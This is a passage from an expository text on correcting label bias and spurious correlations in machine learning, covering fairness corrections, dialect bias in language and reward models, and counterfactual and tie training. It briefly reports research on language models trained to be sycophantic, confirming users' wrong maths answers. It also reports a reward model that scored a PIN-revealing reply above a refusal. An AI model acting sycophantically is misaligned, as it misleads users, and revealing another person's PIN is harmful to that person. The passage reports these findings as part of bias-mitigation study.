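When the only problem is mislabelling, Blum and Stangl prove that this works, given enough data, whenever

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

In the example, the left side is 0.62. The condition is easier to meet when group B is small, because group A's sound labels then outweigh the biased ones. Blum and Stangl also consider data that leave out some members of group B, and compare equal opportunity with two alternatives. The reweighting in the table increases the weight of good outcomes in group B until they are as common as in group A.

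| Correction | Good outcomes missing from B | Good outcomes mislabelled in B | Mislabelling and missing examples together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Works under a condition | Works under a condition | Works under two conditions |
| Equalized odds | Works under a condition | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Works | Works | Fails |

Equalized odds fails on mislabelled data because it also compares the people recorded as bad. In the example, a rule that accepts everyone who passed would accept 10% of the people recorded as bad in group A and 37% in group B. Most of those accepted in group B are good workers with false labels. Reweighting can fail when two biases cancel. If half of the good outcomes are mislabelled and two thirds of the bad ones are missing, the recorded share of good outcomes may be correct, so reweighting changes nothing.

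Equal opportunity also depends on assumptions that designers cannot check from the records. If only a quarter of group B had passed the test, accepting everyone who passed would include 75% of the group's good workers instead of 90%, and equal opportunity would exclude the best rule even with perfect labels. The managers must also have mislabelled good workers at random. If all 50 people they mislabelled had passed the test, the records would show 40 good workers who passed and 10 who failed. The right rule would then accept 80% of the recorded good workers in group B and again violate equal opportunity. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any distribution of data, but still assumes that the most accurate rule the learner can choose is fair.

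Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, make a different assumption. They suppose that a true labelling exists which satisfies the chosen fairness condition, and that the people who produced the recorded labels tried to be accurate. The recorded labels are then as close as possible to the true ones, given the amount of bias in them. Jiang and Nachum measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. From this they derive a formula for the true probabilities:

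P_true(y | x) ∝ P_recorded(y | x) × exp(λ₁c₁(x, y) + … + λ_K c_K(x, y))

Each c expresses one fairness condition, and each λ is an unknown number that says how strong the bias was. For demographic parity, the method finds these numbers as follows:

1. Train a model on the recorded labels, with equal weight on every example.
2. Compare each protected group's acceptance rate with the overall rate.
3. If a group's rate is too low, raise its λ. This increases the weight of its positive examples and reduces the weight of its negative ones.
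4. Train again with the new weights, and repeat.

In the hiring example, if group B is the only protected group and the model predicts each group's average rate, the process stops when a hired applicant from group B counts 3.5 times as much as a rejected one. The 150 hired applicants then carry 60% of the group's total weight, matching the rate in group A. The labels do not change, which Jiang and Nachum consider a legal advantage because a court might regard altered labels as falsified data.

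The correction applies the factor of 3.5 to every member of group B, so it is exact only if prejudice reduced all their odds of being hired in the same proportion. Blum and Stangl's managers do not reduce the odds equally, because halving a 90% chance of a good label divides the odds by 11, while halving a 10% chance divides them by about 2. Designers who use the wrong correction for their managers will give some applicants the wrong scores, and they cannot tell from the records which correction is right.

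Jiang and Nachum tested their method on five standard data sets with four fairness conditions each. In 15 of the 20 comparisons, it violated the fairness condition less than ordinary training and the other corrections they tried. The loss of accuracy varied widely. For demographic parity, error rose from 14.2% to 16.5% on a data set about income, and from 11.6% to 30.1% on one about crime in different communities. These error rates are hard to interpret because they are measured against recorded labels that the method assumes to be biased.

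In a further test, on images of handwritten digits, they did know the correct labels. They changed a random 20% of the training labels to "2". On correct test labels, ordinary training with the altered labels reached 88.2% accuracy, their method reached 96.2%, and a model trained on the correct labels reached 97.9%. But they had told the method that the digit 2 should make up 10% of predictions. To use the method, an employer would similarly need to know what share of each group is really suitable.

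### Separating the tainted data from the fair data

*Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu, 2023) treats discrimination as a difference between two datasets. The training data are affected by discrimination, but the designers want a model that would do well on fair data, which they may never see. The method requires that the protected attribute Z make no difference to predictions for people with the same relevant features X, but it does not require equal outcomes between groups.

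In their example, a fair clerk sets a loan's interest rate at a base rate minus an amount that depends on the applicant's salary. A prejudiced clerk adds a term for race. Suppose this term is +1 for non-white applicants and −1 for white applicants, the two groups are equally common, and postal code has a correlation of 0.6 with race. A model trained on the prejudiced clerk's decisions, with race included, copies them and has an average squared error of 1 compared with the fair rates. A model trained without race uses postal code instead, and the error falls only to 0.36.

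Grabowicz and colleagues include race in the first step so that the model gives the postal code no weight instead of using it as a proxy for race. In the second step, they calculate what the model would predict for each applicant under every possible race and take a weighted average. They use the same weights for every applicant and choose them to fit the training data as well as possible. In the example, the race terms cancel out, and the result is exactly the fair clerk's formula.

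The same method would repair the district model in the hiring example. A model that includes the group predicts 60% for group A and 30% for group B, whatever the district. Averaging the two gives every applicant 45%. The predictions no longer distinguish between applicants, but that is correct if district is the model's only information about them.

The proof assumes that the prejudiced decision equals the fair one plus an amount that depends only on the protected attribute:

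fair data: f(X) + noise

tainted data: f(X) + h(Z) + noise

Under this assumption, the method recovers f(X) up to a constant as the data grow, provided the model can represent the tainted process. If race mattered more for low earners than for high earners, the proof would no longer apply. Designers must also decide which features are fair. If discrimination had reduced non-white applicants' salaries, the method would leave that effect in place unless the designers identified salary as tainted and corrected it first. Grabowicz and colleagues describe how to do this in stages, but designers must know which features the protected attribute has influenced and which of those influences are unfair.

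### Health costs as a label for health needs

All of these corrections keep the existing label, but sometimes a better one is available. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the algorithm in Swisher's example, which US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. It used spending as a stand-in for medical need. Health systems have good records of costs, and sick people generally cost more. But less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same level of need, partly because Black patients have less access to care.

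Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients with the same risk score from the algorithm. Signs of uncontrolled illness showed that the Black patients were considerably sicker. The researchers estimated that correcting this disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No one had to record a false figure for this to happen. The researchers found the problem because they had a separate measure of health. Designers can also use that measure to remedy the problem by training the model to predict illness instead of cost, without assuming that groups are equal or that mistakes are random. An employer who has only the managers' decisions has no such second measure.

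### When the label is somebody's judgement

For some tasks, the labels are human judgements with no measurement behind them. Companies that remove abusive posts train models on text that people have marked as offensive or acceptable, and the rule the models are meant to learn is itself a judgement about how people should speak to one another. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that this labelling was often biased against African American English, a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation. Tweets written in it were more likely to be labelled offensive. Mire and colleagues link such errors to annotators who lack the social context of a message, and to a long-standing prejudice that leads outsiders to hear the dialect as obscene.

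A model trained on these labels can learn to treat features of the dialect as signs of abuse. Adding more annotators from the same population would not correct this, because they would tend to make the same mistake. Asking speakers of the dialect would produce different labels, but someone must first decide that their judgement should count for more. This is again the problem of the two worldviews, and it is harder here because no one can later observe whether a tweet was really offensive, as they can observe whether an employee did well.

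Human judgements also shape chatbots. Developers collect pairs of responses, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict their choices. They then adjust the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They used a program to translate the texts into African American English while keeping the meaning, and assumed that the translation did not change which response was preferred.

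All 17 models identified the preferred response less often in African American English. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. When a user asked for a partner's phone PIN in standard English, one model scored a refusal above a response that revealed the PIN, but it reversed that ranking when the question was in African American English. When the prompt was in African American English, every model also scored replies in standard English higher than replies in the dialect. A chatbot trained with these scores would learn to steer its users towards standard English.

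The results were less clear on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, where six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no significant difference. Part of the bias on the translated texts may therefore be a reaction to unnatural sentences. However, the human-written texts, mostly from social media, had no prompts, so they did not resemble the data reward models are built for.

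The study also leaves open how much the preference labels contribute to the bias. Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the data used to train reward models, so the models may have had too few examples of it. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found that reward models have no consistent preference between the dialects. The models scored isolated words found only in African American English higher than those found only in standard English, but sometimes penalised the dialect in full passages, depending on the task and the model.

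Yang also found differences at stages that don't involve anyone's preferences. She gave language models the same reasoning problems in both dialects, with the same correct answers, and models from every family did worse in African American English. During pretraining, the two versions of a problem would change a model's parameters in less similar directions than two unrelated documents in standard English would. Because the gap exists before anyone collects preferences, fairer preference labels would not remove it by themselves.

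### The ethical case for supervised learning

Sicart, Shklovski and Jones (2021) nevertheless argue in their position paper *Can Machine Learning be Moral?* that supervised learning is the only ethically defensible kind of machine learning. In their view, unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, both take people out of the critical stage of training, so nobody can be held to account. Supervised learning requires people to select the data, classify them and review the results, and each task is a chance to reflect on what the system should do.

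Sicart and colleagues know that annotators are biased. They call classification a moral act and compare the people responsible for it to teachers, who must create the right conditions for learning. They write that "there is no ethical ML without ethical labor" and accept that their proposal would make machine learning more laborious, since it rules out mass labelling through services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where many people do small paid tasks online.

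The health-care case gives their argument some support. Someone explicitly chose cost as the label, so outsiders could identify that choice, criticise it and propose a different one. A discriminatory pattern that nobody had chosen would have been harder to trace to a decision. But reviewing the model's accuracy, the last of their three opportunities for reflection, would not have exposed the mistake if the reviewers had measured accuracy against costs.

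The same case also shows that supervised learning often lacks the careful human labelling their argument depends on. No annotator considered how much care each patient needed. The labels were a by-product of billing, just as the employer's labels were a by-product of hiring. These systems are supervised in the technical sense, but no one did the moral reflection that is supposed to make supervised learning defensible.

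In the case of offensive tweets, people did consider each example, and their judgements were the source of the bias. Sicart and colleagues could reply that the annotators worked under poor conditions, without the context they needed. But it is reasonable to ask for better conditions in any project that relies on human judgement, including reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on people's labelled preferences, so this is no reason to single out supervised learning. Even with better conditions, designers would still have to decide whose judgement to follow when careful annotators disagree.

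## Training against the patterns designers can name

Designers who have found an unwanted correlation can add labelled examples that contradict it. Real counterexamples may be scarce, but designers can often make them by editing existing examples.

### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two inputs that differ only in a feature that should not affect the decision. Creating such pairs by adding edited copies of examples to the training data is a form of data augmentation.

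Suppose 1,000 past resumes mention a chess club, and 100 of them say "women's chess club". The employer hired 20 of those 100 applicants and 450 of the other 900. The designers copy every resume, add or remove the word "women's" in the copy, and keep the original label. The data now contain 1,000 resumes with the word and 1,000 without it, and 470 in each set are labeled as hired, so a model gains no accuracy by using the word.

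Training on edited copies can break a correlation whatever its cause. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that a distorted sample creates. Better sampling removes only the second kind. Designers can also edit features that they cannot delete. Amazon's engineers could have deleted the word "women's", but the only way to remove a sentence's dialect is to translate the sentence.

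Everything else in the copy stays the same. If an applicant attended an all-women's college, both versions of her resume list the college and have the same label, so the model can still learn to score resumes that list it lower.

Designers can strengthen the effect with a consistency penalty, which makes the loss larger when the model treats the two versions differently. For a pair x and x′ with label y, the loss can be

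ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(x′), y) + μ × KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

Here ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, and μ is the weight of the penalty. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses a penalty of this form in experiments on images.

Take an applicant whom the employer hired and whose resume says "women's chess club captain". The copy says "chess club captain". With μ = 1, the loss for some possible predictions is:

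| Predicted chance of hiring, original | Predicted chance of hiring, copy | Loss from the label | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 1.14 | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| 40% | 40% | 1.83 | 0 | 1.83 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

The penalty disappears once the two predictions match, whether the model raises its prediction for the original or lowers its prediction for the copy. Only the label makes the higher pair of predictions better than the lower one. Unlike an anti-bias instruction in a hiring prompt, training on such pairs changes the model itself, but it can make the model worse if there is no reliable indication of which answer is right.

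### Consistency without correct labels

Because the penalty does not depend on a label, developers can also train a model to give consistent answers on unlabelled examples. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested this on language models deliberately given one of four faults. One fault was relying on an unwanted correlation in restaurant reviews. Reviews that mentioned "ambiance" tended to have sentiment scores of 3 or 4 in the training data, and the researchers reversed this correlation in the test data.

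Five of the seven methods used answers the model had generated itself, for example by choosing the answer it was most confident in. These methods had no systematic effect on the models that had learned the correlation, since the fault became less frequent in half of 173 runs.

The other two methods used pairs of prompts, one of which contained a cue that triggers the fault. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to give the same answer with the cue as it gave without it. It reduced the fault by 13.2 percentage points on average and helped in 14 of 20 runs. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model to have similar internal activations for both prompts. It increased the fault by 9.5 points on average and helped in only 6 of 20 runs. Neither result was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show whether consistency training removes or entrenches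 a correlation the model has already learned.

The entrenchment in the paper's title appeared in models with a different fault, sycophancy, here meaning that they confirmed a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem. ACT increased sycophancy by 18.8 points. Africa and Mani point out that these models were already sycophantic, so their answers to clean prompts often contained the fault that the training was supposed to remove. A hiring model that already marks women down because of many other clues could have the same problem. If it were trained to ignore the word "women's" by copying its own answers, it would still use those clues.

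### Learning from ties

A chatbot trained on people's preferences may, for example, learn to be wordy instead of helpful, because raters often prefer long responses. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) studies a remedy called tie training. A tie is a pair of equally good responses to the same prompt that differ in a feature that should not count, such as length. Developers add ties to the training data and choose each "winner" at random.

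Their analysis concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO gives every response an implicit reward, based on how much more probable the training has made it. The difference between the two rewards in a pair is the margin m. For a tie, where each response wins half the time, the average loss is

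−½ × [ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)], with σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when m = 0 and the chatbot has no preference. It is 1.13 when the reward for one version, long or short, is 2 higher than the reward for the other. Training on ties therefore reduces a preference for either length.

To show why this affects only the unwanted feature, Moya and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of core features, which determine quality, and spurious ones. The two responses in a tie have the same core features. If d is the difference in their spurious features, the gradient of the loss, which determines how training changes the weights, is zero for the core features and

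(β/2) × tanh(m/2) × d

for the spurious ones, where β is a constant that controls how far DPO may move the chatbot from its starting point. A tie on which the chatbot is already indifferent has m = 0 and changes nothing.

Ordinary preference data can't do this. Long responses may win more often on average, or they may tend to be better in other ways, so that a model trained on the data partly rewards length rather than quality. Collecting more comparisons from the same source would preserve both patterns.

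Moya and colleagues also find that developers can save effort by selecting the ties with the largest margins, in either direction. In tests ranging from simple linear models to large language models, these ties reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones. But a tie can also increase the total reliance on spurious features, because the rest of the training data counteract the change it produces and the other weights shift in response.

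The method requires developers to name the feature, because they make each tie by applying a known transformation to a preferred response. One named feature may also cover several. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses a related method to update a model's factual knowledge without teaching it a style. It mixes multiple-choice and free-text answers, which differ in their templates and typical lengths, so "style" means something different in each.

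### Patterns that nobody named

The clearest evidence that training against one pattern doesn't teach a model to ignore irrelevant features in general comes from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduces UrbanCars, a set of images in which a model has to decide whether a car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. Each image has two misleading clues, or shortcuts, which are the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training data, each clue independently matches the type of car 95% of the time, so both are wrong in only 0.25% of images.

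Li and colleagues then gave several training methods a record of one clue, of the other, or of both. GroupDRO, one of these methods, puts extra weight on the groups for which the model does worst. The accuracies below follow from the gaps they report:

| Training | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| GroupDRO, background recorded | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
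| GroupDRO, object recorded | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| GroupDRO, both recorded | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

When GroupDRO used a record of only one clue, the model became better at ignoring that clue but performed much worse when the other clue was misleading. All four methods that used such records showed this trade-off. Accuracy on images where both clues were wrong still rose in every case, so suppressing one clue did not make the model worse overall.

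The last row of the table shows the researchers' own method. It trains a separate final layer on each kind of edited image, such as cars with swapped backgrounds, and another layer that estimates which of these layers to trust for a new image. The method needs no record for each image, but designers must know the number and kind of clues.

Li and colleagues also found an unwanted correlation that nobody had planted. ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, contains many pictures of cartons with a watermark in Chinese characters. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every test image, a standard model's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training with edited textures or edited backgrounds increased the watermark's effect on carton recognition from 30 to 36 percentage points. That increase is weak evidence, because the test set has only 50 images of cartons and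 6 points is 3 images, but the UrbanCars results are much larger.

### When partial coverage helps or harms

Alavi offers a theory of why the trade-off occurs. In the simplest version, each feature points to one of two labels, and a linear model adds up their votes. A feature that matches the label in a share u of the training data has strength

s = ln[u / (1 − u)]

Designers cover a feature by editing every training example so that the feature carries no information about the label. The model then gives that feature no weight, and the weights of the other features stay the same. A prediction is correct if the features that point to the right label are stronger than those that point to the wrong one.

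Suppose a skills test matches the label for 80% of past applicants (a strength of 1.39), the word "executed" for 75% (1.10) and living in the north for 90% (2.20). The model accepts everyone with a positive total score. The table gives this score for suitable applicants who passed the test.

| Suitable applicant | Nothing covered | Word covered | District covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the word, lives in the south | 0.29 | −0.81 | 2.48 |
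| Does not use the word, lives in the north | 2.48 | 3.58 | 0.29 |
| Does not use the word, lives in the south | −1.91 | −0.81 | 0.29 |

Covering the word harms the southerners who use it. The model had accepted them because the word and the test together outweighed the district, but the test alone does not. In general, covering a feature turns a group's correct predictions into errors if the feature supported the right answer and the group's score was positive but no greater than the feature's strength. Li and colleagues describe such results as increased reliance on the other shortcut, but accuracy can fall this way without any such increase, as it does here, where the model relies on the district no more than before.

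The worst score in the table still rises, from −1.91 to −0.81, and Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy never falls as designers cover more features. Designers don't have to cover every feature, because all groups are safe once the intended feature is stronger than the uncovered features combined. Covering the district is enough here to meet this condition. Designers who know only about the word cannot check the condition, because they don't know the strength of the pattern they have not found.

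Alavi used AI tools to help develop the theory and draft the proofs, and tested the results in simulations. The rule agreed with the fitted models in more than 99% of cases. Tests on photographs of birds, with the background and a watermark as misleading clues, showed smaller effects in the predicted direction. Covering the background reduced accuracy on photographs where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Covering both clues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

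In another experiment, Alavi added eight artificial clues to pictures of cats and dogs and trained networks to ignore four of them. The networks did not learn to ignore the other four. On images where only those four were misleading, accuracy fell by 42 points on average. It fell significantly in 11 of the 15 groups of such images and rose in none.

The theory assumes that the features vary independently among people with the same label. Proxies for the same protected attribute usually do not. For example, members of group A might be more likely both to use the word and to live in the north. If two proxies always agree, covering one achieves nothing, because the model can get the same information from the other.

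Designers who do not know which pattern matters can edit many features at once. Alavi trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 12 kinds of rewritten text. Accuracy on a set of deliberately difficult examples rose from 59.0% to 64.7%, and no selection of the 12 that Alavi tried raised it more. Alavi also proposes an automated search for more patterns to edit.

### Imperfect edits

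An edit can change information that should affect the decision. Removing a career break from a resume might hide a clue to the applicant's sex but also change her years of experience. If a program that checks the edits accepts this one, the training data will contain the edited resume with the original's label.

Alavi calculates how many such mistakes the simple model can tolerate. If the intended feature matches the label in a share p of the data, and the uncovered features have a combined strength R, the share of bad edits must stay below

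[p − σ(R)] / (2p − 1)

In the hiring example with only the district covered, p is 0.80 and σ(R) is 0.75, so the limit is about 8%. If the designers cover the word too, R is zero and the limit rises to 50%. Bad edits weaken the intended feature, which matters more when other patterns still compete with it.

In the bird photographs, bad edits pasted in a bird of the other type but kept the label. With only the background covered, 5% bad edits reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, although the theory had predicted a limit of 10%. After this prediction failed, Alavi lowered the limit to 3% to account for one type of bird making up only 21% of the images. The corrected limit fits the results, but the experiment is not an independent test of it.

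A consistency penalty can make bad edits more harmful. With 10% bad edits, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it. The penalty rewards identical predictions for both images in a pair, even when they show different types of bird.

Edits can also fail to change the feature they target. When Alavi used an image generator instead of exact edits, only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the kind of background. Worst-group accuracy on the photographs with two clues was 78.9% with the generator's edits and 98.2% with exact edits.

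### Overt and covert prejudice

Chatbot developers have long known that their models might make racist statements, and they can use human feedback to train against them. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) asked in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* whether this training also removes prejudice that the models express without mentioning race.

The researchers adapted the matched-guise technique from linguistics, in which people hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers. Their main material was 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins with "I am". They inserted each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities the model gave to adjectives such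 as "intelligent" and "lazy". A second set had 2,000 tweets in each dialect without matching meanings, which is closer to how real applicants' texts differ.

Researchers tested 12 versions of five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For every model, the adjectives most strongly associated with African American English were mostly or entirely negative. The models also matched its speakers to less prestigious jobs. When the only evidence in an imaginary trial was a text by the defendant, the models convicted speakers of African American English in 68.7% of cases and speakers of standard English in 62.1%. For defendants who had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of standard English. These tasks are artificial, but dialect affected the decisions even though no prompt mentioned race.

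Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of training with human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which had not received it, with its successor GPT-3.5, which had. They rated the models' top five adjectives on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| What the researchers measured | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt: adjectives for African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 | Yes |
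| Covert: adjectives for speakers of the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 | No |

The journal article omits the minus sign from the first figure. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), includes it, and the reported test result fits a negative value. When the question named African Americans, GPT-3's adjectives included "aggressive" and "lazy", while GPT-3.5's included "brilliant" and "imaginative". When the only cue was the dialect, both lists included "dirty" and "lazy".

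Hofmann and colleagues suggest that overt racism disappeared because developers knew about it and trained against it. Common sets of human feedback contained no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. This explanation fits the results on images, where training against one clue left the others in place. But the researchers did not test it by adding such examples, and they compared only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways. They detected no improvement in covert prejudice, but this does not show that feedback can never reduce it.

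Larger models processed African American English better than smaller ones and showed less overt prejudice, but more covert prejudice.

Later studies have found dialect bias in other sets of models. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models with adjectives relevant to housing, and all of them linked African American English to more negative adjectives than standard English with the same meaning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six models preferred to continue African American English text in standard English.

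The format of the question also affects how much bias a model shows. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) used the same translated tweets as Hofmann and colleagues but asked models to rate the writers on a scale, either separately or in direct comparison. Bias was stronger in direct comparison. Employers who test a hiring model on one applicant at a time could therefore underestimate its bias when it ranks applicants against each other.

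Now that researchers have named the pattern, developers could use the translated tweets as counterfactual pairs, or ask for the same answer in both dialects and treat the two as a tie. They would still need to cover other dialects. *From a River in Gilead* also reports a bias against Nigerian Pidgin, with different stereotypes from those attached to African American English, so training on pairs from one dialect might not remove the bias against the other.

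## Training with named groups and unknown proxies

Designers who know which group each person belongs to can compare the model's decisions between groups. This comparison measures the combined effect of all proxies, including those nobody has thought of. It is a strong reply to premise 4 of the case against supervision, that designers must know an unwanted rule before they can choose examples against it.

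### Why designers need no list of proxies

A model may combine thousands of features, but it gives each applicant one decision. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted applicants who belong to group A is

P(G = A | Ŷ = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) × P(G = A) / P(Ŷ = 1)

If both groups have the same acceptance rate, then P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) equals P(Ŷ = 1). These terms cancel in Bayes' rule, so P(G = A | Ŷ = 1) equals P(G = A), group A's share of all applicants. An observer who learns that the model accepted someone therefore learns nothing about that person's group. In the earlier hiring example, 80% of the people the district model accepts belong to group A. Under demographic parity, 50% would, the same share as among applicants. If the district, the word "executed" and a hundred unlisted features together favoured group A, the acceptance rates would differ, and a designer could detect this by comparing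 the two rates.

Under equalized odds, the same argument applies among people with the same recorded outcome. It holds only on average, and only for the attribute and population the designers measured. For example, decisions that are independent of sex can still depend on age.

A hypothetical model accepts everyone from the north of the city, plus southerners who hold a certain certificate. As before, 400 of the 500 people in group A live in the north and 400 of the 500 in group B live in the south. None of group A's southerners have the certificate, but 300 of group B's do. The model accepts 80% of each group, so demographic parity holds. Among southerners, however, it accepts 75% of group B and nobody from group A. Parity also depends on where people live. In another city, where each group is split evenly between the districts and the same share of each group's southerners hold the certificate,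 the model would accept 50% of group A and 87.5% of group B.

### Equalized odds by adjusting a finished model

Hardt and colleagues show how to reach equalized odds without changing the training. Their method adjusts the decisions of a finished model:

1. Train the model with no fairness condition.
2. Using labelled data with group records, calculate each group's true positive rate and false positive rate. If the model gives scores, do this for every possible cut-off.
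3. Work out which pairs of rates each group could have if the organisation overrode some decisions at random.
4. Among the pairs that both groups can reach, choose the one whose mistakes cost least.

Suppose a model accepts 90% of the qualified people in group A and 10% of the unqualified, but 70% and 30% in group B. Half of each group is qualified, and both kinds of mistake cost the same. The best pair that both groups can reach is then 70% and 30%. To get there, the employer leaves group B's decisions alone. In group A, it accepts a random 75% of the people whom the model recommends and a random 25% of those whom it does not:

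0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70; 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30

Accuracy in group A falls from 90% to 70%, and no decision in group B improves. Hardt and colleagues regard this as useful because poor predictions for one group now cost the organisation money, which gives it an incentive to collect better data about that group. Until it does, the method only makes some decisions worse.

Equal opportunity, which compares only people with good outcomes, is easier to satisfy. Each group gets its own cut-off, and no decision has to be random. Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost of each condition with 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They imagined a lender who profits from borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account, and calculated its profit as a share of the most it could earn:

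| Condition | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for all races | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one cut-off for everyone, Black borrowers who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. The single cut-off does not depend on race, as "fairness through unawareness" recommends.

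The adjustment uses only the score, the group and some overall statistics, so an organisation can apply it to a model that it bought and cannot inspect. But the organisation has to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, and it holds people from different groups to different standards. In US law, that can itself count as disparate treatment.

### Using the group only during training

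Designers can try to avoid this problem by using the group in training and withholding it afterwards. They add a penalty for unequal acceptance rates to the ordinary loss:

average loss + μ × |acceptance rate in group A − acceptance rate in group B|

The finished model receives only the other features. Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018) object in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that such a model can meet the condition by discriminating within groups based on irrelevant features.

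Their example involves hair length, and the numbers in this version are invented. An employer receives applications from 200 men and 200 women, and only experience predicts how well they will work. Of the applicants, 120 men and 60 women have long experience. Another 40 men and 70 women have moderate experience. Of these, 3 men and 63 women have long hair.

One model accepts everyone with long experience, and accepts people with moderate experience only if they have long hair. It accepts 123 men and 123 women, and satisfies demographic parity without using sex as an input. But among people with moderate experience, it rejects seven women because they have short hair and accepts three men because they have long hair. The penalty caused the model to use hair length as a proxy for sex, which it would not have done under ordinary training.

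An employer who used sex openly could ignore hair and accept the 120 men with long experience, the 60 women with long experience and the 60 most experienced of the 70 women with moderate experience. Lipton and colleagues prove that separate cut-offs give the best accuracy for a given limit on the gap between groups, and they argue that it is better to use the attribute openly than covertly. The objection doesn't refute the reply to premise 4, since the acceptance rates are equal. But a designer who controls only the average can't tell which features the model used to equalise it.

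### A test that can refuse to return a model

A penalty also gives no assurance that the gap will stay small among new applicants. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) address this in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, which proposes what they call Seldonian algorithms. The user defines a forbidden behaviour as a function g of the model that is positive when the behaviour occurs, and chooses a tolerable probability of error δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

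P(g(returned model) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

A typical algorithm works in three steps:

1. Divide the data at random into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find an accurate model that seems likely to avoid the forbidden behaviour.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on g for that model. Return the model if the bound is zero or less, and otherwise report that no solution was found.

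An employer might forbid an acceptance rate for group B that is more than 10 percentage points below group A's, with δ = 5%. For n people from each group in the second part, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, adds a margin of

√[ln(1/δ) / n]

to the gap that the employer observes. If the observed gap is 4 points and n is 500, the margin is 7.7 points. The true gap could plausibly be 11.7 points, so the algorithm returns nothing. With 2,000 people from each group, the margin is 3.9 points, the bound is 7.9, and the model passes.

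Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on records of Brazilian university students, using entrance exams to predict their later grades. Standard methods predicted grades that were, on average, too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference in average error between men and women within the limit the researchers had set.

The guarantee covers any proxy, because the test measures only decisions. It requires that future applicants resemble those in the data and that the designers did not use the second part to choose the model. If they kept testing new models on that part, one would eventually pass by luck. The test covers only the behaviour that the user wrote down, so the hair-length model could pass it.

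### Waterbirds and the worst-performing group

The methods so far compare rates of acceptance. Robustness researchers more often compare accuracy, and their standard test is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds have the matching background:

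| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 |

A model that classified the birds by background alone would be right on 95% of these images. The designers know that the background is a problem and have recorded it as "land" or "water", but they have not listed the ripples, tree trunks and shades of blue that a network could use to recognise it.

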